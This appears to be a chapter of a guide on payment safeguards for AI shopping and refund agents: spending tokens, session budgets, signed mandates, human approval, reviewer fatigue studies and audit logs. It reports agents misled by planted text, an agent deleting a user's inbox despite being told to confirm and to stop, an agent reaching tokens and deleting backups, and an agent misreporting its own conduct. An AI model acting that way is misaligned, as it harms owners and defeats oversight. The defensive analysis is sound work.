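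The tokens identify the seller more safely than a virtual card does. For a virtual card, the agent supplies the seller's name and web address, so the owner approves whatever the agent typed. For either token, the agent passes on an account identifier and Link works out which seller it belongs to. If planted text has misled the agent about the seller's name, the error is more likely to be caught with a token. A shop that relies on a virtual card's merchant limit should test whether the card fails at a different seller.

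A virtual card number can also leak. Stripe advises developers to write the card details to a file, because anything the tool prints on screen can end up in the model's input or in a log. But a thief who found the number after the supplier had charged the card could not use it.

### Budgets for many small payments

An owner can reasonably approve a $180 order, but not each of a thousand two-cent lookups. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built AgentCore payments for agents that make many small purchases, such as data, web articles or the use of another model. AWS released a preview in May 2026, and *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced the full version in August. The agent pays from a wallet of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

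Every payment takes place within a session, which has an expiry time and can have a budget. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes. Before signing a payment, the service checks the amount against the remaining budget and refuses any payment that would exceed it. If signing fails after the service has deducted the amount, it returns the amount to the budget. The model isn't involved in these steps, so planted text can't raise the budget.

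Suppose the shop's agent pays two cents each time it looks up a supplier's price, and a fault makes it repeat the lookup ten times a second. The agent would use up a $100 budget in a little over eight minutes. A $5 budget would stop it after 25 seconds, so the budget matters far more here than the expiry time.

AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* requires an expiry time of between 15 minutes and 8 hours, but the spending limit is optional. An agent in a session without a limit could spend everything in the wallet before the session expired.

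A budget also covers only one session. Anyone who can open sessions can start another when the first session's budget runs out, so ten sessions of $100 allow $1,000 in spending. According to *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, which AWS published while the service was in preview, the role that configures sessions can't make payments, so no single role can both raise a budget and spend it. This separation fails if a developer gives the agent's software both roles.

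The budget also does not restrict which sellers the agent can pay. To restrict sellers, AWS recommends adding Cedar rules on the paid tools an agent may call.

### Why the owner fills the wallet somewhere else

The agent can't spend more than the wallet contains, however many sessions it opens. This protects the owner only if the agent can't add money. Otherwise, a manipulated agent might keep refilling a $50 wallet from the owner's bank account.

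The owner adds money on a page that the agent can't access, run by the wallet provider (either Coinbase or Stripe's Privy). Card and bank details therefore stay out of the model's input, and planted text can't make the model reveal them. The agent can't spend the money until the owner gives permission in a separate step. Neither step has an API, "by design", according to Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

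According to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*, a Coinbase user can let an agent's permission last 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, with 30 as the default. A Privy permission lasts until the user revokes it, so if the user tries an agent for an afternoon and forgets about it, the agent can still spend indefinitely.

The developer's own keys are a weak point. Coinbase notes that the API key and wallet secret stored in AgentCore can also be used directly on the wallet, including to send money outside the usual payment flow. A program that holds them can bypass the session budget. AWS keeps its copy in an encrypted vault that the agent's code can't read, but a developer who hosts their own version of the Coinbase funding page puts the same keys in a settings file. A coding agent working on that computer might find them, as the PocketOS agent found its access token.

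AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* lists customers including Anchor Browser, whose agents pay for web content, and Travala, a travel company whose customers book hotels through AI assistants. It gives no transaction volumes, so it doesn't show how heavily customers use the service.

### A limit that the supplier can check

With Link and AgentCore, the supplier sees only that the payment works, not whether the owner asked for ten boxes or a hundred. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the owner's approval in a signed document, called a mandate, that the supplier can check for itself. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and changing the document makes the signature invalid.

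AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the payment method. It goes to the company that supplies the payment credential, to the merchant's payment processor and sometimes to the card network. (Accounts of the first version, such as *Agents of Commerce*, describe three mandates.)

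If the owner is present, the supplier first signs the cart of boxes and tape. The agent passes the purchase details to a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not use a language model. The owner reads the details and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash (a short code calculated from the cart's contents), so neither is valid for any other cart.

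If the owner wants the agent to buy later, they approve "open" mandates, which state conditions instead of a final purchase. For example, the mandates might let the agent buy ten boxes in brown or white and two rolls of tape from either of two suppliers, for no more than $180, before the mandates expire that evening. The open mandates also name the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's secret key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key and presents them with the open ones.

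The supplier then compares the cart with the conditions. AP2 treats this as a matching problem. Let R be the total quantity the owner asked for and C the total quantity in the cart. Let F be the largest quantity that the supplier can match between the two without counting any item twice. The cart passes only if

F = R = C.

The owner asked for 12 items. Ten brown boxes and two rolls of tape give F = R = C = 12, so that cart passes. The cart fails if the agent adds a third roll, which raises C to 13, or leaves out a box, which lowers F and C to 11. The agent therefore can't add an item to the order, even if the price stays under $180.

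The parties can verify different things:

| Party | What it can verify |
|---|---|
| Supplier | The cart is the one it signed, and the goods and seller meet the owner's conditions |
| Credential supplier and card network | The amount, recipient and payment method meet the owner's conditions |
| Supplier's payment processor | The credential belongs to this cart |
| Card issuer, if it receives the payment mandate | The owner's authorisation covers this amount and recipient |

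The card issuer sees that the owner authorised $180 to this supplier, but the payment mandate identifies the cart only by its hash. The issuer would need the checkout mandate to learn that the money paid for boxes and tape, and the agent or the supplier could produce it in a dispute.

A valid signature also may not prove that the owner approved, because AP2 lets the trusted surface sign with either the user's own key or a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. If it signs with the company's key, the supplier is trusting the company that the owner approved.

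### What a signature can't count

A credential can carry the limits for a single purchase, but not a running total. AP2 allows a signed mandate for repeated orders, such as one a month for a year, with an overall budget. The mandate doesn't change when the agent spends money, so somebody has to keep a record of earlier payments and check it before the next one.

This affects one-off mandates as well. The agent could present the same open mandate to both approved suppliers, and each would see valid signatures and a cart that meets the conditions. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the owner can't rely on the agent to obey. The company that supplies the payment credential is better placed to prevent the second purchase because it receives both requests.

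AgentCore avoids this difficulty by checking every payment against one record of the session's spending. Link can do the same, since it issues each credential itself. But with both, the supplier can't verify anything independently.

### How far AP2 and Verifiable Intent have got

Mastercard has a related framework called Verifiable Intent. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association best known for passkeys, AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent is represented and verified as evidence. If the owner disputed the supply order, this evidence should help establish what they authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether it stayed within those limits. The two overlap, since AP2's mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence.

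Google and Mastercard have contributed both frameworks to the FIDO Alliance, which announced the contributions on April 28, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The FIDO Alliance says a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using them as the starting point for its own specifications. AP2 has public code samples, and developers can combine it with the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online checkouts. But the FIDO specifications are unfinished, and a shop can't assume that its suppliers or bank will accept either kind of evidence. For an order this week, a virtual card is more practical because the supplier needs only a card form.

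### An authorised purchase can still be a bad one

Suppose the agent pays $160 for the boxes when the other approved supplier sells the same ones for $110. The signatures are valid, the quantities match and the total is within the limit, but the owner has overpaid by $50. If the agent places the same order every week, the waste comes to $2,600 a year.

An agent making small payments could also stay within its budget and spend all of it on useless data. AgentCore can connect agents to a Coinbase directory of more than 23,000 paid services. Coinbase reviews some of them by hand but doesn't guarantee that any particular one works correctly.

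Some wishes are also hard to turn into conditions. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but AP2 has no standard condition for distance from the stage. Somebody would have to list the acceptable seats or define a new kind of condition and exactly how to evaluate it. If the agent leaves the seat location out of the mandate, it can buy two seats at the back and the purchase will pass every check.

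In AP2, the agent also drafts the mandate, and a person must approve it. Mellafe Zuvic's rule for ScopeGate would forbid this, because it bars any part of a policy from coming from a model, even indirectly. If planted text leads the agent to write $800 instead of $180, the owner has to notice the wrong amount on the screen, and people don't always read what they approve (the next section covers this). Once the owner has approved the mandate, any change to it, by the agent or anyone else, invalidates the signature.

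*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a red-team study of a shopping agent built on AP2, found that planted text could change how the agent ranked products and make it reveal private user data. Google released AP2 version 0.2 about three months later, on the day of the FIDO announcement, according to its post *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. Version 0.2 requires ordinary code to validate the mandates and keeps language models out of the trusted surface. These rules make it harder to pass off an altered purchase as an approved one, but they don't help an agent rank products. The specification also doesn't define how the agent works out what the user wants.

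The owner can reduce the problem by leaving the agent less to decide. For boxes the shop reorders every month, the mandate can name the exact product, the cheaper supplier and a total just above last month's price. For a request such as "find us a better supplier", the owner can't name the supplier in advance, so the credential can only limit how much a poor choice costs.

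## When should a person confirm, and how reliable is confirmation?

Human confirmation means that a person must approve a specific action before it takes effect, as when a till requires a manager's PIN before a cashier's refund goes through. Limits on keys, amounts and cards can't establish whether Anna's lamp arrived broken, but a person who looks at her photo and past claims is more likely to find out. Confirmation takes staff time on every request, and it prevents a loss only if the person notices what is wrong, which people in the studies so far often fail to do.

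### Who holds the refund while somebody decides

The simplest approach is to tell the model to ask first. The agent proposes a $40 refund on order 1128 in a chat window, then waits for a yes. But nothing forces it to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Planted text could also make an agent act without confirmation, and a misled model that still asks may describe the refund wrongly.

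The software around the model can instead hold the call until a person approves it. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* gives an example built with Portia, an open-source framework for agents. The agent reads a customer's e-mail about a hoverboard that won't turn on, compares it with a written refund policy and decides whether to pay. Before the refund tool runs, the framework runs a hook, which the model can't skip because it is ordinary code. The hook pauses the agent and shows a person the request and the agent's reasoning. If the person types "y", the refund goes ahead. Otherwise the program ends without paying.

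The hook only works, though, if it checks for the right tool call. The Portia example checks for a tool named `create_refund`, but Stripe's MCP server now creates refunds through its general writing tool, `stripe_api_write`, so a shop that copied the example unchanged could have a hook that never runs. The hook also does nothing if somebody takes over the agent's software or the agent finds the key and sends a request straight to Stripe.

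The payment company can also hold the refund until a person approves it. Stripe keeps the pending request on its own servers, so the refund stays on hold even if an attacker controls both the model and its software. But if the agent can operate a browser in which the owner is signed in to Stripe, it might be able to click the approval button itself. The owner could avoid this by approving refunds only on a phone that the agent can't access.

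| Who pauses the refund | If planted text misleads the model | If an attacker also controls the agent's software |
|---|---|---|
| The model, by asking in chat | It may not ask, or may describe the refund wrongly | No protection |
| The agent's software | The pause still happens, but the agent's reasoning may be false | The attacker can remove the pause |
| The payment company | The pause still happens | The pause still happens, unless the attacker can also use a reviewer's account |

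### Stripe's two approval procedures

Stripe's procedure depends on how the agent connects. If a staff member connected it through OAuth, that person confirms. Anna's refund would go as follows:

1. The agent requests the refund. Stripe withholds it, and the agent gives the staff member a link.
2. The staff member opens the link, reads the details in the Dashboard and clicks "Approve".
3. Stripe gives the agent an approval token.
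4. The staff member tells the agent to try again, and this time the refund goes through without confirmation.

If the staff member doesn't approve the request within 24 hours, it expires. Since the link comes from the agent, a careful person would check that it leads to Stripe before signing in.

Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a different procedure for agent keys. The API returns an `approval_required` error, and Stripe automatically sends a request to the owner's designated reviewers, who have 14 days to respond. If one of them approves, Stripe completes the refund without further action from the agent. People can't approve their own requests, but Stripe counts the agent's key as a separate party, so an owner who works alone can still approve what the agent asks for.

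Automatic completion saves a step but can lead to duplicate refunds. If the agent's software treats `approval_required` as an ordinary failure, the model may request the refund again. When the lamp is part of a $120 order, a reviewer clearing a queue could approve both requests. The facts can also change within 14 days. Anna might write again after a week and get her $40 from a staff member, then receive another $40 when somebody approves the original request. The reviewer needs to see the order's current refunds, and the shop should cancel any pending request that a staff member has already dealt with.

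The agent should also wait to e-mail Anna until Stripe reports that the refund succeeded, because an approved refund can still fail.

### What Stripe's rules can and can't cover

By default, Stripe requires approval when an agent key creates a refund, cancels a subscription, creates a payout, converts currency or starts an outbound payment or transfer. The owner can edit or delete these defaults. Unless the lamp shop's owner did so, all 12 of its daily refunds would go to a person for approval.

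A rule can depend on the amount, who is acting (a team member or an agent key) and how many requests arrive in a given period. The owner can join conditions with "and" or "or". For example, one rule could require approval for any refund above $60, or for every refund once more than 20 have arrived in an hour. A rule can also block an action outright.

However, only one active rule can apply to a given action. The owner can't use one rule to send refunds above $60 to a reviewer and another to block refunds above $500. The shop would have to enforce the $500 limit in its own checking program. For the same reason, the owner can't use separate rules to send medium refunds to a supervisor and large ones to themselves.

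Some useful rules aren't among the defaults. The owner can require approval for changes to the bank account that receives payouts and for credits to a customer's balance. The owner can also require approval for changes to the approval rules themselves, so that one person can't quietly remove them.

These rules can't cover price edits, coupons or promotion codes. If the agent's key allows price edits, it could cut the lamp's price to $4 while the $40 refund waits for a reviewer. The AI application's tool-approval setting shows `stripe_api_write` for both refunds and price edits, so an owner who gets tired of the prompts and permanently allows that tool would stop seeing prompts for either. Stripe would still hold the refunds for review, but nobody would review the price edits before they took effect.

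Somebody also has to notice an approval request. Stripe sends e-mail notifications only to reviewers whom the owner names individually. If the owner assigns reviews to everyone with the "Support specialist" role, those reviewers have to remember to check the queue.

### An agent that only makes proposals

Square (2026) says every action by its own agent, Managerbot, needs the seller's approval before it takes effect. Managerbot works inside the seller's Dashboard, and Square opened it to more US sellers in April 2026. It monitors sales and stock, drafts staff schedules and marketing campaigns, and points out catalog problems such as duplicate tax rates. VentureBeat describes a dashboard in which the proposed tasks wait in a queue.

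This suits the jobs Square lists, which don't include refunds. The owner sees a finished schedule and knows whether the Saturday shift looks right. But if every proposal needs approval, minor issues like a missing product photo take the owner's attention away from mistakes that could cost hundreds of dollars. Square also says sellers "feel confident delegating more as they go" because their approval is needed. That confidence is justified only if sellers catch the bad proposals, and Square gives no figures on how often they do.

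### Which refunds are worth a review?

Suppose the agent gets a refund wrong with probability p, and each wrong refund costs the shop L. Without a review, the shop loses p × L on average. A reviewer who catches a share r of the errors reduces this to p × (1 − r) × L, but each review costs c. The review pays for itself when

p × r × L > c,

or, put another way, when L is greater than c / (p × r).

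If 3 percent of refunds are wrong, the reviewer catches 80 percent of those, and a review takes three minutes at $30 an hour, then c is $1.50 and the threshold is

$1.50 / (0.03 × 0.8) = $62.50.

If the reviewer catches only 40 percent, the threshold doubles to $125. The lamp shop's average refund of $40 is below both thresholds. Reviewing all 12 refunds would cost $18 a day and prevent an average of $11.52 in losses.

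The formula leaves out the cost of refusing honest customers. If the reviewer refuses 5 percent of legitimate refunds, and each refusal costs $20 in disputes and lost business, the cost of each review rises by about 97 cents and the first threshold rises from $62.50 to about $103.

For a price edit, L is the amount the shop loses before someone notices the mistake. Cutting every price by 10 percent costs $1,200 a day, so with the same p and r, a $1.50 review would save an average of $28.80 if the error would otherwise last a day. The shop gains far more from reviewing price edits than from reviewing $40 refunds, although Stripe's rules cover only the refunds. A change of bank details is worth reviewing almost however long the review takes, because L could be the whole balance.

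The review also has to happen before the payment or refund is issued. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often an agent should ask for confirmation during a long task, found that most systems let people inspect only the final result. That may be fine for a draft report, but a refund would already have been issued by then.

### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that p is the same for every amount, which is a reasonable approximation for misread order numbers because they are about as likely on a $30 order as on a $90 one. But an attacker who knows or guesses the $62.50 threshold will ask for $62. Bad refunds then collect just below the threshold, where nobody reviews them, and almost all the requests that reviewers see are honest. Sixteen refunds of $62 would cost the shop $992 without any review, unless a cumulative cap stopped them first. The attacker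 also chooses the story behind each request, so r is likely to fall too.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows payment companies to skip the usual security check on online payments of up to €30, as long as the customer's payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. The lamp shop could similarly let small refunds through until they reached $250 since the last review, then have a person look before any more went out. That would mean about two reviews on a normal day, and it would limit a run of small false refunds to $250.

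The shop could also review a random tenth of the refunds below the threshold. With 12 such refunds a day, this would cost about $1.80 a day. If reviewers caught 80 percent of the bad refunds they saw, someone who attempted 16 would have a 74 percent chance of being caught at least once. The shop would need its own software to track a running total or pick a random sample, because Stripe's rules have no condition for either.

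### Evidence from coding

The threshold depends heavily on r, which may be low for several reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many prompts in a row. Automation bias leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own.

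Most of the measurements come from programmers who use coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a single command or gives people more to disagree with.

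Anthropic also reports a controlled test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

People rarely caught what the automatic check missed. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Having a person review the commands that the check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

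Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have been their own. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), missing or inadequate user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports had both problems). A refund prompt that showed only a payment number would have a similar flaw, because the person approving it couldn't tell from the number whose money it was.

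*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. A refund on Beth's order instead of Anna's is a similar hidden defect, because the amount is right and the order exists.

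A reviewer's approval record also doesn't show how much they trust the agent. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users let the company's coding agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can reflect fatigue. A shop's software therefore shouldn't stop asking the owner to confirm refunds just because they approved the last fifty.

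### Evidence from spending and procurement

There is much less evidence about payments. The closest evidence on small purchases is Yan's study, in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of e-mail and travel. The agent occasionally proposed actions that nobody had asked for, including two purchases.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including both purchases, to the participant. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. The table shows how many of the people who saw each purchase approved it.

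| Unrequested purchase | Person decides every action | Model screens first | Person sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

In the third group, which set rules in advance, 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" for spending, so they still had to decide later, and most then said yes. Likewise, an owner who requires the agent to ask about refunds only postpones the decision. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that let the most through.

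The comparison between groups is weaker than it looks. The third column leaves out people who had already chosen "allow" or "never", and Yan enlarged that group later without random assignment. Participants also had no real money at stake, and some may have decided they wanted the insurance.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 volunteers on requests from an agent that handled e-mail, documents and procurement. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, the volunteers approved 55 percent of the requests that broke those instructions.

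None of these studies measured shop staff reviewing real refunds, so an owner can't simply take r from them. If p and c stay the same, review is worthwhile for refunds above $111 when the reviewer catches 45 percent of errors, as people did with the ordinary prompt, but only above $368 when the reviewer catches 13.6 percent, as the coding testers did. A shop could measure its own rate by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong refund to the queue, with payment disabled.

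### What the reviewer needs to see

Hossain and colleagues gave different groups different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The values, the user's instructions and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
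| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving participants more facts. Arranging the facts better also seemed to help, but each group had only 20 people, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Participants also rejected slightly more legitimate requests as the display became more detailed. Half the requests were bad, so participants had more reason to stay alert than a shop employee who sees a wrong refund a few times a month.

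The last display was meant for actions that look harmless until the reviewer connects them with an earlier step. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, but the agent has built the file from raw invoice rows. At the lamp shop, a $40 refund to Anna looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the shop has already given her a $40 credit for the same lamp.

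The reviewer's screen for that refund should therefore show:

- the owner's rule in its original words, such as one refund or credit per broken item;
- the customer, the order, the item, the exact amount and the card that will receive it;
- the combined effect, which is that Anna would receive $80 for a $40 lamp;
- her e-mail and photo, labelled as her claim;
- whether the shop can still cancel the refund afterwards, and for how long;
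- anything missing, such as a delivery confirmation.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the best display, the same number as with the plain log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

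### Why the facts should come from records

The Portia reviewer sees the agent's own reasoning beside the refund request. If planted text has led the model to pay, it may also have shaped that reasoning, in which case the reviewer reads a convincing argument for a false claim. Even an honest explanation can anchor the reviewer to the agent's conclusion. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias or deliberately wear reviewers down with requests.

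Anthropic dealt with the same problem in its automatic check. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to make a bad decision. The model performed worse when Anthropic also showed it the explanations and the tools' results. That test was of a model, so it doesn't prove that people would do better without explanations, but anchoring is a reason to expect that they would.

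The approval screen should show the customer, the amount and any earlier refunds, using data from the shop's order database and the pending request. Stripe allows software to attach a reason to an approval request, but a reviewer should treat a reason the agent wrote as an unverified claim. The screen could also hide that reason until the reviewer has looked at the order.

Records can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks what the agent does and works out the combined effect of each proposed action. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence on six. When the researchers gave it incomplete records, it detected only 64 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86 percent. A confident statement on the screen could therefore be wrong, so the reviewer should be able to click through to the record behind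 it.

The same monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. With one model as the agent, blocking reduced the share of attack runs that ended in a forbidden action from 43.3 to 5.0 percent. The researchers suggest leaving clear cases to software and sending people the ones where evidence is missing. In the lamp shop, software would refuse the $80 total, and a person would look at a doubtful photo.

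### Tying the approval to the amount and the payee

A careful review is wasted if the agent can change the refund afterwards. The European regulation has a rule against this for online payments. Under it, customers usually have to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces a code that authorises the payment, which the payment company may accept only once.

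Under the regulation's dynamic linking rules, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The payment company must also protect the information on the payer's screen, because a code tied to $400 would not protect someone whose screen showed $40.

These rules protect people who make payments and don't govern a shop's refunds, but the shop can copy the method. Suppose the owner approves a $40 refund on order 1128 for claim 507. The checking program stores those values with the approval and compares them with the agent's refund call before letting it run. If the agent asks for $400 or names order 1182, the program refuses. It also refuses if the agent repeats the correct request, because each approval works only once. An expiry time of a day or so would stop the agent from using an old approval after the facts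 have changed.

The regulation also allows one code for a batch of payments, tied to the total and the list of payees. The lamp shop could review its 12 daily refunds together, but it should tie the approval to each refund separately. If the owner approved $30 for Anna and $50 for Beth, swapping the amounts would leave the total and the payees unchanged.

A reviewer may also want to correct a request instead of refusing it. The Singapore Consensus describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one where a person approves the action as it stands and one where they can change its values first. If the agent asks to refund Anna's whole $120 order, the owner could reduce the amount to $40. The approval must then cover the corrected amount, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it back.

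When an agent uses its own key, Stripe completes the pending request itself, which makes the request difficult to change after approval. When an agent uses a staff member's login, the agent sends the refund again with the approval token. Stripe says the agent can retry "the operation" but doesn't say whether the token would work for a different amount. A shop could test this by approving a $1 refund in a test account and having the agent retry with $2. For purchases, Link's wallet explicitly requires a new approval if the total increases.

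A new Payment Services Regulation will replace the directive behind the current European rules. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) expects the regulation to apply from the first half of 2028, and another firm, Dudkowiak, considers its content effectively settled.

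## What must the audit log record, and who bears a loss?

An audit log is a protected record of what the agent requested, the result of each check, who approved the action and what the payment system did. It helps the owner stop a bad batch of refunds and find the other refunds in it, although it can't prevent the first wrong one. It may also affect who bears the loss, because the outcome of a dispute over an agent's payment can depend on what somebody told the agent to do.

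### One refund in the log

Suppose the shop's software picks Anna's $40 claim for a random review, and an employee named Maria approves it. The log might show the following:

| Field | Example | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and key | Refund agent; the key's name, not the key itself | Checking program |
| Source request | E-mail 88213, claim 507 | Shop's mail and claims software |
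| Proposed values | Refund $40 on order 1128 | Model |
| Policy and decision | Refund policy version 14; allowed after review; $320 of the $600 daily cap already used | Checking program |
| Approver | Maria, who saw the order, the photo and earlier refunds | Approval screen |
| Idempotency key | claim-507-lamp | Shop's claims database |
| Processor result | Succeeded, with Stripe's request and refund numbers | Stripe |
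| Time | Proposed 10:02:15, approved 10:06:41, completed 10:06:43 | Synchronised clocks |

Only the proposed values come from the model. The policy version matters because the owner may change the rules next week, and an investigator would need to know which rules applied to Anna's refund.

The program should write the request to the log before sending it to Stripe, then add the result as a second entry. If it logged everything afterwards, a crash before it did so could leave a refund with no record. If a request has no result in the log, the owner should check with Stripe before anyone tries again.

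The log should also record refused calls. If the agent tries to refund 40 strangers' orders and the check blocks every attempt, no money moves, but the owner needs to find out what text the agent has been reading.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

An agent's explanation of why it refunded an order may be plausible but wrong, because the model generates it from whatever is in its input when the owner asks. Text that misled the agent into paying might also shape its explanation. If the session has restarted, the agent may have no record of the refund. In Project Vend, the agent's statements about its own behaviour were unreliable. It said it would stop handing out discount codes but was offering them again within days.

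The model's explanation is still worth keeping, labelled as its output, because it may show which sentence the model misread. But the owner can test the other records by running version 14 of the policy on the same values, which should give the same decision every time, while asking the model again may produce a different explanation.

### How to make tampering visible

Someone who steals money through the agent has a reason to edit the log afterwards. In an append-only log, software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. The shop therefore corrects a mistake by adding a new entry that refers to the old one.

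Hash chaining makes alterations detectable. Each entry gets a hash, the kind of short code that AP2 uses to tie a mandate to a cart. The program calculates it from the new entry and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If a thief changes a $400 refund in entry 50 to $40, the entry no longer matches its hash. To hide the change, the thief would have to recalculate that hash and every later one, which a computer can do in moments. The shop therefore needs to send the latest hash somewhere the thief can't reach, perhaps to its accountant every hour. A recalculated chain wouldn't match the accountant's copy. Entries added since the last hourly copy have less protection, and an entry that was false when it was first recorded still looks valid.

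Separate custody means that whoever can issue refunds can't also control the log. Otherwise, one call could delete the log along with everything else, as happened to PocketOS's backups. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* recommends storage that prevents changes to files that have already been written, in a dedicated account that few people can access.

### What to leave out

The log should identify a secret key by name and omit the key itself, because anyone who can read the key can use it. The log should also omit card numbers, since Stripe's refund number is enough to trace Anna's money and a log without card details is less useful to a thief.

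Append-only storage makes it more important to keep secrets out of the log, because the shop can't easily remove them. Customers' personal details raise a similar problem if the shop later has to delete them. The shop can keep Anna's e-mail in a separate store and log only the message's number and hash. If the owner has a language model review the log, this also helps keep instructions planted in a customer's message from reaching the model.

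### The card industry's logging rules

Businesses that handle card data have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). Version 4.0.1 was still current when the council invited comments on it in June and July 2026, according to the council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026).

Requirement 10 covers logs. Businesses must record, among other things, each person's access to cardholder data, everything administrators do, failed attempts to gain access, changes to login credentials, and any stopping or pausing of the log itself. Each entry needs six details:

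- the user;
- the type of event;
- the date and time;
- whether it succeeded;
- where it originated;
- the data or system it affected.

For Anna's refund, these details would identify the key that made the request and show that it succeeded. They wouldn't include the $40, the policy version or Maria's approval, so a shop that recorded only the minimum couldn't tell whether the refund was justified.

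The standard also limits who can read the logs. Businesses must protect logs against changes, promptly copy them to a system that is hard to alter, and set up alerts for any change to existing entries. Clocks must agree across systems, because otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether an approval came before or after a payment. Businesses must use software to help review the most important logs at least once a day. They must keep logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The council's reason is that intrusions often go unnoticed for a long time.

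These rules mainly protect card data. They cover fewer systems in a shop that leaves its card data entirely to a processor, but the shop can still use the rules as a starting point for its refund log.

### What Stripe records

Stripe keeps several records of its own:

| Stripe record | What it contains | How long it stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Request logs | Calls, the values sent and Stripe's responses | 31 days for lookups; 15 months for other requests |
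| Events | Changes in the account, such as a successful charge | 13 months, but only a summary after 30 days |
| Activity Logs API | Changes to keys, staff roles and passwords, among others | 6 months |

Stripe's *View API request logs* explains that request logs include actions taken in the Dashboard as well as calls from software, so an owner can find a refund whether the agent or an employee issued it. According to Stripe's support pages, the logs keep refund requests longer than lookups. If a customer questions a refund after two months, the owner can still find the refund request in the logs, but not which orders the agent looked up beforehand.

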